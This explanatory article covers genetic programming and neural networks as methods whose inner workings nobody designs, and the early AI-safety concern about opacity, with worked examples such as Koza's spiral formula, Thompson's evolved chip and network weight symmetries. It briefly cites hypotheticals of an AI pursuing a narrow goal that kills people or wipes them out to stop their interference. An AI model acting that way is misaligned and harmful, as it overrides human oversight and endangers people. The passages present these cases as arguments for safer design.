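# Genetic programming, neural networks and the safety problem of AI that nobody designed in detail

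## What emergent methods have in common

Genetic programming and artificial neural networks are two families of artificial intelligence (AI) techniques that produce systems whose inner workings nobody designed in detail. In genetic programming, a computer generates many small programs at random, keeps the ones that do best at a task, and makes new ones by recombining and altering them. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths of those connections to reduce the network's errors. Both are emergent methods, meaning that people specify a search or training process and a measure of success, and the process produces the system's internal structure.

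Around 2000 a few researchers began to argue that emergent methods were the wrong way to build very capable AI. A person can inspect every part of an evolved program or a trained network and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does. This may hardly matter for a program that sorts mail, but the builders of a machine that makes plans in the world and improves its own design would want to know what it is going to aim at, and they would have no obvious place to look. Such a machine was hypothetical then, as was using a neural network to make one. The strongest AI systems of the 2020s are trained neural networks, so the arguments are now relevant to existing systems.

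### Writing a system and searching for one

Suppose an engineer needs a program that predicts a car's stopping distance from the moment the driver sees an obstacle. She can write it by hand. The program adds the distance covered while the driver reacts, which is speed times reaction time, to the braking distance, which is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the predictions are too short on wet roads, she can trace the error to the deceleration value, which is too high for a wet surface, and add a rule for rain.

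Symbolic AI applies the same approach to larger problems. It represents knowledge as explicit statements and uses explicit rules to draw conclusions from them. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, explains that in logic-based systems people typically write the statements by hand, and the logic determines what each one means. A reader can list the rules, find the faulty one and change it.

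A program written by hand can still be hard to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who made many of the early safety arguments, gives an example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A program turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It keeps the room at about 73, though the number 73 may appear nowhere in the code. Still, somebody chose 72 and 74 for a reason, and a colleague can ask what it was.

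The engineer could also leave the formula to a search. She collects five hundred measured stops and supplies three things:

- a space of possible systems, *S*;
- a measure of success, which is a function *f* that gives each system *s* in *S* a score *f*(*s*);
- a procedure that changes the current candidate, or a whole population of candidates, in a way that tends to raise the score.

None of this has to include anything about reaction times or deceleration. The engineer doesn't have to build in what she knows about cars, except through her choice of what to measure.

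For genetic programming, *S* might be every formula, up to some length, built from the speed, a set of constants and the operations of arithmetic. The measure, called the fitness function, could be the negative of the total error over the five hundred stops. The procedure starts with perhaps a thousand random formulas, nearly all of them useless. It favours those with smaller errors, swaps pieces between pairs of them (crossover), randomly changes some pieces (mutation), and repeats this for many generations.

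With a neural network, the engineer first fixes the wiring, for example one input for the speed, ten units in the middle and one output. That makes 20 connections, each with a weight, the number that sets its strength, plus an adjustable offset for each of the 11 units after the input. *S* is every possible setting of those 31 numbers. The measure can be the same error as before. Training starts from random settings. It works out whether raising each number would increase or decrease the error, moves all 31 slightly in the direction that decreases it, and repeats these two steps thousands of times.

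Either search may produce a mechanism that predicts stops about as well as the hand-written program does. When rain makes the predictions wrong, the engineer can correct the deceleration in the hand-written program. The network has no separate deceleration value to correct, and an evolved formula has one only by chance. She could try to edit the formula by hand if she can follow it, but the usual remedy is to measure some stops on wet roads, add wetness as an input, and run the search again. People who use emergent methods generally change the data or the measure instead of repairing the mechanism directly, and then check whether the next mechanism is better.

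### Blind changes and guided ones

The two methods use the error differently. In ordinary genetic programming, mutation alters a formula without regard to what is wrong with it, and the procedure uses the error only afterwards, to decide which formulas to keep. In network training, the error determines the change itself. This works because weights are numbers, and changing one slightly changes the output slightly, which gives training a slope to follow. Program text mostly lacks such slopes. There is no small step from a plus sign to a division sign, so a search over programs has to try the division and see whether the error falls.

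Blind variation makes sense when testing a change takes little computation and thinking about it takes a lot. Yudkowsky illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power for improving a design, and each test of a change uses 10. It can spend 990 units thinking of the best change it can find and test that one, think for 90 units about each of ten changes and test them all, or test a hundred changes at random. Natural evolution, which he describes as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero, has only the last option. Genetic programming is close to natural evolution in this respect, but people choose the fitness function, which makes it directed evolution, meaning evolutionary search that designers set up for a purpose. Network training does not fit this comparison very well, because each step follows the slope at the current weights, so its changes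 are not blind but involve no foresight.

Still, the two methods were often grouped together, and for good reason. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called neural networks and evolutionary computation "generically intelligent", as opposed to generally intelligent. Researchers can apply them to any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient" for the available computing power. Roughly, this means the search can get from bad candidates to good ones through steps small enough for it to find. He thought this also explained their popularity, since they need no existing machinery around them and a researcher can use them at once. He said the same of standard symbolic tools, such as expert systems, and held that none of these methods could substitute for a mind with many specialized parts.

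Some researchers saw the lack of a specification as the whole attraction. In his 1996 master's thesis at the University of Sussex, Alastair Channon defended the artificial evolution of intelligence and proposed dropping the explicit fitness function too, because "we cannot specify what intelligence is". He evolved neural structures in a simple virtual world. This is a borderline case for the three-part pattern, since selection then has to come from the simulated world rather than from a measure someone has written down as a formula. The two methods also combine easily, as they do in Channon's thesis, since evolution can choose a network's wiring, its weights, or both.

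### The two traditions up to 2000

Neural networks are older than genetic programming. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts gave a mathematical treatment of idealized neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an early trainable network, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such networks could not do, which helped to discourage American funders. Paul Werbos described in his 1974 dissertation how to train networks by backpropagation, a way of calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, but the technique caught on only after others rediscovered it in the 1980s. The revival in that decade was called connectionism, an approach to AI and cognition that uses networks of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Much of it came from psychology, where James McClelland, David Rumelhart and their colleagues,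 for example, used networks to model how people recognize words.

John Holland published *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the founding book on genetic algorithms, at the University of Michigan in 1975. These algorithms search by keeping a population of candidate solutions, selecting the better ones, and recombining and mutating them. Holland's candidates were typically strings of symbols that stood for a solution. John Koza, who had taken his doctorate at Michigan in 1972, used computer programs as the candidates instead. His 1992 book *Genetic Programming* gave the method its name and presented many worked problems. The field had its own journal, *Evolutionary Computation*, from 1993.

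The revival also restarted an argument about which approach was right. In his essay *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky, by then the best-known critic of early neural networks, favored systems with both connectionist and symbolic parts. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky defined connectionism as the idea that "you cannot explicitly program intelligence" and classical AI as the manipulation of meaningful symbols, and called both "flat wrong". So his later case against neural networks was not an argument for the symbolic AI of the time.

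By 2000 both methods had practical uses, mostly narrow ones. Engineers used neural networks to dispatch groups of lifts and to judge the ripeness of bananas by smell, and researchers at Sony had evolved walking gaits for a four-legged robot. Neither method looked like the obvious way to reach human-level AI, and many machine-learning researchers were turning to support vector machines, a statistical technique with a tidier theory. Yudkowsky thought evolution was an ineffective way to build an AI, but he still argued against it because the idea was so popular among academics that an evolutionary project might have ten times the money and hardware of its nearest rival.

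### Friendly AI and the people who worried

Concern about programs that nobody understands predates the institutions that later took it up, and MIRI quotes several early examples. In 1977 the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice and asked for programs that are "intelligible and explicit". Blay Whitby, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI were trivial compared with those of neural nets and genetic algorithms, because people could test such software without ever knowing exactly how it worked. Safety engineers faced the more immediate question of whether to allow a neural network into a system whose failure could kill someone. In 1999 Rodvold observed that developers could learn little about why a network produced a given result by inspecting its numbers.

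The other group worried about machines that did not exist yet. It formed on mailing lists, above all the Extropians list, a forum for technological optimists. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described that list with affection while reporting complaints that it neglected practical matters. Its offshoots included SL4, a list on superintelligent AI and related risks, which opened in February 2000. On 27 July of that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name MIRI in 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, its official purpose in the early years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute's announcement of its tax-exempt status, which the Foresight Institute carried, put "seed AI" first among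 its subjects. Seed AI is AI that people design to understand, modify and improve itself. The institute therefore had a rival design to promote when it criticized other methods.

In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his theory of "Friendly AI", his term, for comment, and version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June. *Creating Friendly AI* defines the term as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. In the glossary, the term can also mean the field of study, an AI that was designed to be Friendly, or an AI that currently is Friendly. The capital F marks a technical term that covers any behaviour people would call friendly, whatever produces it, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human affection.

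The demand was severe because the definition includes systems that have improved themselves far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail once the AI outgrew them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force, so safety had to come from the AI's goals. His stock illustration of getting the goals wrong is an AI whose only task is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It converts the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. The AI has no malice, but its optimization target, the outcome it is built to bring about, leaves out everything else that people care about. The detailed content of Friendliness remained unsettled, and Yudkowsky (2004) revised that part of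 the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

A few people outside the institute were thinking along similar lines. Yudkowsky (2000) reported in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Minsky had suggested an AI assigned to prove the Goldbach Conjecture might wipe people out to stop them from interfering, but that Minsky hadn't got very far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed what motivations people ought to give a superintelligence, which he defined without specifying how it would be built. Bill Hibbard, another researcher concerned with safe AI, argued in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that safe AI depends on the political process and that the institute was badly wrong to dismiss government regulation.

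### A loosely used word

These writers used "emergent" for several different things, two of which Yudkowsky distinguished in 2001. A phenomenon may be emergent because it arises at a higher level of a system from simple rules at a lower level, as a whirlpool arises from the forces between water molecules. It may also be emergent because nobody deliberately designed it. He noted that people discussing Friendliness usually meant the lack of design, and he complained of "emergence abuse", the habit of declaring that any trait one likes or fears will simply emerge. He too used the word loosely in a 2001 message, *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, where he predicted that some behaviours of his planned AI would be emergent and others deliberate, as if the two words were opposites.

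"Emergent" also had a more romantic meaning. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* considers the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think. Someone can reject that hope and still use an emergent method, because the method adds a training procedure and a measure of success to the neurons. The safety arguments against genetic programming and neural networks don't depend on that hope either. They depend only on the more modest meaning, that a process made the structure and no person designed it.

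## How genetic programming produces programs nobody wrote

Swapping random stretches of text between two ordinary computer programs will almost certainly produce something that doesn't run. Genetic programming needs random changes that leave a program runnable, so it usually represents programs as trees instead of lines of text. Each operation sits at a branching point with its inputs below it. In the tree for (x·x)+1, the plus sign is at the top. Below it are the number 1 on one side and a multiplication on the other, with an x on each of the multiplication's two branches. Every branch is a complete formula in itself, so the computer can replace any branch with another and still have a program that runs.

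### From random trees to a working formula

People make several decisions before a run starts. They choose what may appear at the ends of branches (the inputs and some constants) and which operations may join them. This is rarely a full programming language. For a robot that mops floors, the ingredients might include instructions to move, turn and swish the mop. Each operation has to accept whatever any other operation returns, because a random cut can bring any two together. Division by zero would halt a program, for example, so genetic programming normally uses a "protected" division that returns 1 in that case. People also choose the fitness function, the size of the population and a rule for stopping. The computer does the rest:

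1. It builds the first population at random. For each tree it picks an operation for the top and then something for each empty place below, until every branch ends in an input or a constant. A depth limit keeps the trees from growing forever.
2. It runs every program on the test cases and scores the results.
3. It selects parents. In the commonest method, the tournament, it draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Only the ranking counts, so one exceptional program can't take over the next generation at once, and a mediocre one still has some chance.
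4. It makes the next generation. Crossover copies one parent, cuts off a random branch and puts in a copy of a random branch from the other parent. Mutation puts in a newly grown random branch instead. Some programs go through unchanged.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a program scores well enough or the generations run out, and returns the best program it has found.

Suppose the target is x²+x+1 and the test cases are x = −1, 0 and 1. The population includes the programs (x·x)+1 and x+1. Crossover happens to replace the 1 in the first program with the whole of the second.

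| Formula | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, x²+x+1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| First parent, (x·x)+1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second parent, x+1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Child, (x·x)+(x+1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The child is perfect, but crossover could have replaced a different part of the first parent. If the second parent had replaced the whole multiplication, the child would have been (x+1)+1, with an error of 1. If it had replaced either x, the child would have been equivalent to x·(x+1)+1, which is also correct but has a different structure. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page from John Koza's company, reaches the same target in this form after one generation with a population of four, and calls the example contrived. Real runs use thousands or millions of programs, and typically make about 90% of each new generation by crossover, 8% by copying and 1% by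 mutation.

Three test cases are also too few. The formula x³+x²+1 matches the target at −1, 0 and 1, so it would have had an error of 0 too, but at x = 2 it gives 13 instead of 7. In practice, people test on dozens or hundreds of values.

### Code that does nothing, and why it spreads

One of the random formulas in the run from Koza's company was (x+1)−0. A human programmer would delete the subtraction, but leaving it in did not lower the formula's score, which depends only on what a program returns.

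Useless code can be much larger than that. Adding (x−x)·T to the perfect child above leaves its error at 0, because x−x is always 0. T can be any formula, from a single number to a page of trigonometry. A reader who sees T first may spend a long time on it before noticing that it makes no difference.

Such padding can help a program's offspring. The child (x·x)+(x+1) has seven parts, counting every operation, input and constant, and a random change to any of them will usually break it. If T has 50 parts, the padded version has 62. If every part is equally likely to change, the change falls inside T about four times in five and does no harm. Both versions score the same, but more of the padded version's offspring will work, so padded programs can become more common.

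In the early 1990s researchers noticed that the average program in a population often stayed about the same size for some generations and then began to grow rapidly, while the scores hardly improved. They called this bloat. Bloated programs take longer to run, are harder to interpret and may do worse on new data. By the late 2000s researchers had several explanations but no agreement on one. One of the oldest is the protective effect of padding. Another is that useless branches tend to sit low in the tree and so to be small. When crossover replaces one of these, the child works as well as its parent did, but the replacement is on average bigger than the branch removed. A third is that, for almost any level of performance, many more long programs than short ones reach it, so a search that wanders among equally good programs will drift towards the long ones.

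Some mathematics narrows this down. Let p(ℓ, t) be the probability that selection in generation t picks a program with ℓ parts. As long as crossover treats the two parents alike, the expected average size in the next generation is

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t), summed over all sizes ℓ.

Crossover doesn't appear in the formula because, on average, it adds as many parts as it removes. Suppose half the programs have 10 parts and half have 30, for an average of 20. If selection picks the longer ones 60% of the time, the expected average rises to 22. If it picks both equally often, the average should stay at 20. To explain bloat, we therefore have to explain why selection favours longer programs. A more recent proposal is that crossover keeps producing many tiny programs, which can't solve anything interesting, so selection discards them and the average length rises every generation.

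Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* prints a formula that Koza produced with genetic programming. Koza wanted a formula that would tell which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. He started with 10,000 random formulas, left the machine running while he was on vacation, and came back to one that classified every point correctly. It has 179 parts, and it is hard to see what they have to do with spirals. It twice divides y by y, which equals 1. In four different places it divides the sine of x by the sum of the same two constants. It also contains eleven nested choices of the form "if *a* is no greater than *b*, return *c*, otherwise *d*". The outermost one takes x−y if y is no greater than x, and 2y otherwise, and compares the result with x².

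Kelly writes that almost any high-school algebra student could describe the two spirals in one elegant line. That seems optimistic, but a mathematician could certainly describe them more briefly than this formula does. Some of the formula is easy to simplify, by replacing y/y with 1 and adding the two constants together. But what remains has no names, no comments and no division into parts that each do one job, because none of these affects the score. The repeated pieces look a little like subroutines, but each copy sits in different surroundings, so working out what one contributes doesn't tell you what the others do. Koza went back through the formula's ancestors and eventually worked out how it solved the problem.

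### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Everything in Koza's formula is at least written down. That isn't true of the circuit Adrian Thompson describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). At the University of Sussex, he used a genetic algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this was impossible because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond.

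The candidates were strings of 1,800 bits, which determined what each of the 100 cells computed and where its signals went. Strictly, this is a genetic algorithm rather than genetic programming, but the search works the same way. Thompson kept a population of 50 and loaded each candidate onto the real chip instead of simulating it. He played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. His earlier attempts had registered only whether the output counted as high or low, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the new score, because circuits that passed the input straight through to the output could otherwise score a few points and the search could get stuck on them.

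Nothing in the first population could do the task at all. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000, after two to three weeks. He was busy with another project, so the experiment, he notes, "consumed no human time".

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half had no path of wires to the output and could apparently be ignored. He held each cell, including these, at a constant value in turn, and left it fixed if the circuit's behaviour didn't suffer. In the end, there were 32 cells he could not fix without harming the circuit's behaviour. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. One computed a value that no other part of the circuit received, yet holding that value constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply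 wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the range of about 10 °C that the population had been exposed to, but made occasional errors when he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and a further 100 generations restored full performance.

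Engineers avoid such dependence by following design rules. In a digital circuit, every cell must settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again, so the designer can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson's search had no such rule and selected for whatever the transistors happened to do. During the search, the oscilloscope showed waveforms that he thought would look absurd to a digital designer.

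Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later re-examined the circuit with a much larger set of techniques. They redrew it as a logic diagram with three interacting parts and found that it responds to the length of a single pulse. The input stays high for 500 microseconds with the low tone and 50 with the high one. During that time, two of the parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and the third is also static. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output is correct for the pulse's length. Something in the chip therefore measures time while all three parts appear static.

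The researchers did not identify the mechanism. They monitored the power consumption, brought internal signals out to the chip's pins, and built a detector for stray pulses, which caught none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced its behaviour. They guessed that a tiny stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

They did explain much of the rest. The pulse length slightly changes the starting state of one part of the circuit, so that part begins to oscillate slightly differently. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. The puzzling unconnected cells lie next to or form part of the signal paths between the parts, and they adjust delays that the result depends on. Thompson and Layzell also considered the risk an engineer would care about most, that the circuit might suddenly misbehave after working for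 months. Even without knowing how the circuit keeps time, they could judge this very unlikely, because every high half of the input wave resets the logic to the same stable state.

This case is extreme, because most evolved programs run in software, where the physics of the chip doesn't affect the result. Still, Thompson had all 1,800 bits and a complete wiring diagram, and together they did not fully describe the mechanism.

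### Hillis's sorting networks

An evolved sorting network can be much easier to explain than Thompson's circuit. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. evolution.ml's *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks* shows an optimal network for four numbers, which takes five comparisons. The first two each put one pair of numbers in order. The third compares the smaller numbers from each pair to find the smallest of all, the fourth compares the larger ones to find the largest, and the fifth puts the remaining two in order.

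In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network that sorts 16 numbers with 65 comparisons and conjectured that no network could use fewer. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found one with 60. Danny Hillis evolved networks for the same problem on the Connection Machine, a 65,536-processor computer he had designed. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports populations of 65,536 networks that ran for up to 5,000 generations. Pairs of networks reproduced by splicing their lists of comparisons together, mutation changed single comparisons, and each network's score was the share of test inputs it sorted correctly.

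The best network needed 65 comparisons. Populations tended to settle on a few decent networks and stay there, and after the first generations most of the tests were too easy to separate good networks from better ones. So Hillis evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs and scored a point for every input that the network at its location failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it soon multiplied. Hillis later said the tests would "shrink that hill" on which an imperfect program had settled, forcing it to move to another. With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

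People contributed more to this network than they do in an ordinary run, which starts at random. Most of the best networks known at the time began with the same 32 comparisons. Hillis put these into the initial population, so the search had to find only the rest.

He could see every step of what it found, and each step was simple. He could also check the result completely. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tests are enough to prove that a network for 16 numbers works. But in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, he recalled that he "couldn't explain how they worked". He meant that he couldn't say why this particular sequence of instructions should sort numbers, as one can for the four-number network.

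Hillis was recalling this more than 25 years later, and the 1990 paper prints the network without explanation, so it isn't clear how hard he tried to understand it. He also remembered the programs as much more efficient than any he could write himself, which may well be true, though Green had done slightly better by hand. Hillis explained his difficulty by saying that people understand things by turning them into causes and effects, and that not everything is simple enough for this. If he is right, deleting useless code and adding comments would not have helped much. A proof that the network always works would still not explain why it does.

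### Evolved formulas that people can read

Other evolved programs are easy to read. *Genetic Programming (GP)* (AI Newsletter, 2004) describes the editor's attempts to evolve small utilities in Prolog, a language based on logic. One utility had to check whether an item is in a list. The first working versions often had four or five clauses, several of them with unnecessary conditions. When he also rewarded short programs, the search quickly found the two-clause textbook version, in which an item is in a list if it comes first or is in the rest of the list. A slightly harder utility, which joins two lists, took 261,000 generations and 13 million candidates.

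The standard remedy for bloat is to reward short programs. In the simplest version, the search subtracts a penalty for length, so that a program with score *f* and length ℓ gets *f* − *c*·ℓ. Choosing *c* is difficult, because the programs still bloat if it is too small, and the search finds extremely short programs that do nothing useful if it is too large. Many systems limit the size of the trees instead. DEAP's *Symbolic Regression Problem*, a tutorial for a programming library, limits their height to control bloat. Koza found that penalizing length from the start of a run gave simple but mediocre formulas, and had some evidence that it works better to find a good formula first and shorten it afterwards. According to *Out of Control*, he wasn't much troubled by the mess and considered the taste for short formulas a "human esthetic".

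Many users choose genetic programming because they want a readable formula. They have measurements and want an equation that fits them, but don't know what form it should take. With ordinary regression, they have to choose the form first and then fit the numbers in it, while genetic programming searches for both. Chemical plants, for instance, use evolved formulas to estimate what a sensor would read in a place where installing one would be difficult or expensive. The output is an equation in quantities the engineers already know, such as the readings of other sensors. Practitioners advise simplifying the equation before showing it to a customer.

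Such an equation is easier to read than Koza's spiral formula because people have kept it short and chosen meaningful ingredients, although the search itself is the same. This suggests that evolution doesn't always produce something incomprehensible, but it is weaker evidence about large programs, since a length limit also excludes anything that takes more space to express.

Sometimes people learn something new from an evolved program. In the late 1990s Lee Spector and his colleagues evolved algorithms for quantum computers that did better than any previous approach to the same problem. They extracted the key component of one and used it to improve several related algorithms, which would have been difficult without some idea of what it did.

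## Why a trained neural network is hard to read

Someone who reads an evolved formula can at least recognize its parts, because a plus sign means addition wherever it appears. Training a neural network produces a list of weights, and a weight of 0.37 means little until the reader knows what the two units it connects respond to, which usually nobody has decided.

### Units, layers and one step of training

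A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and an offset *b*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It applies a fixed nonlinear function *f* to this sum and passes on the result, *f*(*z*). Around 2000 a common choice was the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

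Each layer of units takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden, and their units get their roles from training. A network with no hidden layer is fairly easy to read, because each weight sets how strongly one known input affects one known output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that such a network has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world supplies.

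For a training example with correct answer *t* and network output *y*, the error can be E = ½(y − t)². Training changes every weight by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation efficiently computes all these rates at once. It starts from the output, where the error signal δ is y − t if the output unit is a plain sum, and works backwards. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the signal of every unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of *f* at the hidden unit. The rate for a weight is the signal of the unit it leads to times the input that the weight multiplies.

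The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input *x*, a weight *w* from the input to a tanh unit, and a weight *a* from that unit to the output. In this example, *x* = 1, *w* = 0.5, *a* = 1, there are no offsets, and the correct answer is 1.

1. Going forwards, the hidden unit gives tanh(0.5) = 0.462, so the output is also 0.462 and the error is 0.145.
2. Going backwards, the signal at the output is 0.462 − 1 = −0.538. The rate for *a* is −0.538 × 0.462 = −0.249. The slope of tanh here is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786, so the hidden unit's signal, and with x = 1 also the rate for *w*, is −0.538 × 1 × 0.786 = −0.423.
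3. With η = 0.1, *a* becomes 1.025 and *w* becomes 0.542.
4. The output is now 0.507 and the error 0.122.

The learning rule doesn't specify what any hidden unit should represent. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made the method famous, reports that hidden units nevertheless come to represent important features of the task. Which features they represent, and which units take part in representing them, depends on the data and the random starting weights.

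### Different weights, same network

Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden tanh units are enough to compute it. Here are two ways to set their weights, with an output that simply adds up what it receives:

| | Weights from the two inputs | Offset | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, unit 1 | 10, 10 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Setting A, unit 2 | 10, 10 | −15 | −0.5 |
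| Setting B, unit 1 | −10, −10 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Setting B, unit 2 | 10, 10 | −5 | 0.5 |

Rounded to whole numbers, the units then behave as follows:

| Inputs | A: unit 1, unit 2 | A: output | B: unit 1, unit 2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | −1, 1 | 0 |

Settings A and B are the same network, but a reader might conclude that they work differently, describing A as "at least one input is on, minus both are on" and B as "not both are on, plus at least one is on". Setting B lists the units in the other order and reverses every sign on the unit that detects both inputs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of the weights into a unit reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the sign of the weight out of it cancels the change. The two settings therefore give the same output for every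 possible input, including fractions.

With *n* hidden tanh units there are *n*! orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so every setting of the weights is one of *n*! · 2ⁿ equivalent settings. The exclusive-or network has 8. A layer of ten units, such as the one in the stopping-distance network, has 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200. Reed and Marks (1999) add in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that when a network has several hidden layers, the numbers for each layer are multiplied together.

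In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of their weights are the only ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units without changing its output, provided that none of its units is redundant. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) extends this to networks that agree only approximately. If a series of networks of the same size comes closer and closer to computing what a network with no redundant unit computes, their weights also approach its weights, up to order and sign. The result doesn't specify how close the outputs have to be before the weights look alike, so two separately trained networks with similar test scores may still differ by more than order and sign.

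Redundant units let even more sets of weights compute the same function. If two units have identical incoming weights and connect to the output with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, any other pair that adds up to 0.5, such as 0.1 and 0.4, would give the same result. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies this and similar cases, such as a unit whose output never changes. With ReLU units, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, one can double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it without changing the network's output, so the size of a single weight has no fixed meaning.

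This makes it pointless to compare two networks weight by weight, because unit 3 in one may be unit 7 in the other with its signs reversed. But it doesn't make either network harder to understand. Anyone who understood setting A would understand setting B once they noticed the relabelling, much as they would recognize x+1 in 1+x.

### Information without an address

The exclusive-or network is easy to explain because each hidden unit detects something that has a name. Training often produces units that detect things with no name. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes both local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, and the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in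 many items. When an item is inactive, the network can still recreate its pattern from the weights, but the pattern has no separate location because every weight helps to store many patterns.

Suppose a network has to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. It could have a middle unit for *cat* and another for every other word. Or its middle units could respond to sets of words, such as all the words that begin with *ca*. Each active unit then supports every element of meaning that any word in its set has, and an element switches on only if all the active units support it. A single unit settles very little, but the overlap of the sets can settle the meaning almost completely. If each word activates *u* units, each unit responds to *w* words, and a share *p* of all words have a certain element of meaning, the probability that this element switches on wrongly is

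(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With 10 active units per word, 20 words per unit and an element that 1% of words share, this is about one in 40 million.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to do the task. It had 30 units for the letters of three-letter words, 20 in the middle and 30 for elements of meaning, and it learned 20 words with randomly chosen meanings. The units were partly random and the learning procedure was not backpropagation, but neither difference matters here. Although there were enough middle units for each word to have its own, training spread the words over the units. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words. If each word had had its own unit, the removal would have wiped out one word and left the other 19 unaffected. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made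 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

The researchers also damaged all the words at once by adding random noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network on most of the words, it also got much better at the omitted ones, even though these were unrelated in meaning to the words it retrained on. The same weights stored all the words, so retraining on some of them also helped restore the others.

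Hinton and colleagues regarded this sharing as a virtue. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will automatically apply this to gorillas too, because the two animals have similar patterns and the change to the weights affects both. The same property is a nuisance for someone who wants to correct a single fact, as with the deceleration in the stopping-distance network. Hinton and colleagues also warned against reading too much into networks whose connections were set by hand. The person who set them easily believes they understand the network's behaviour, but if that behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, the understanding "can often be illusory".

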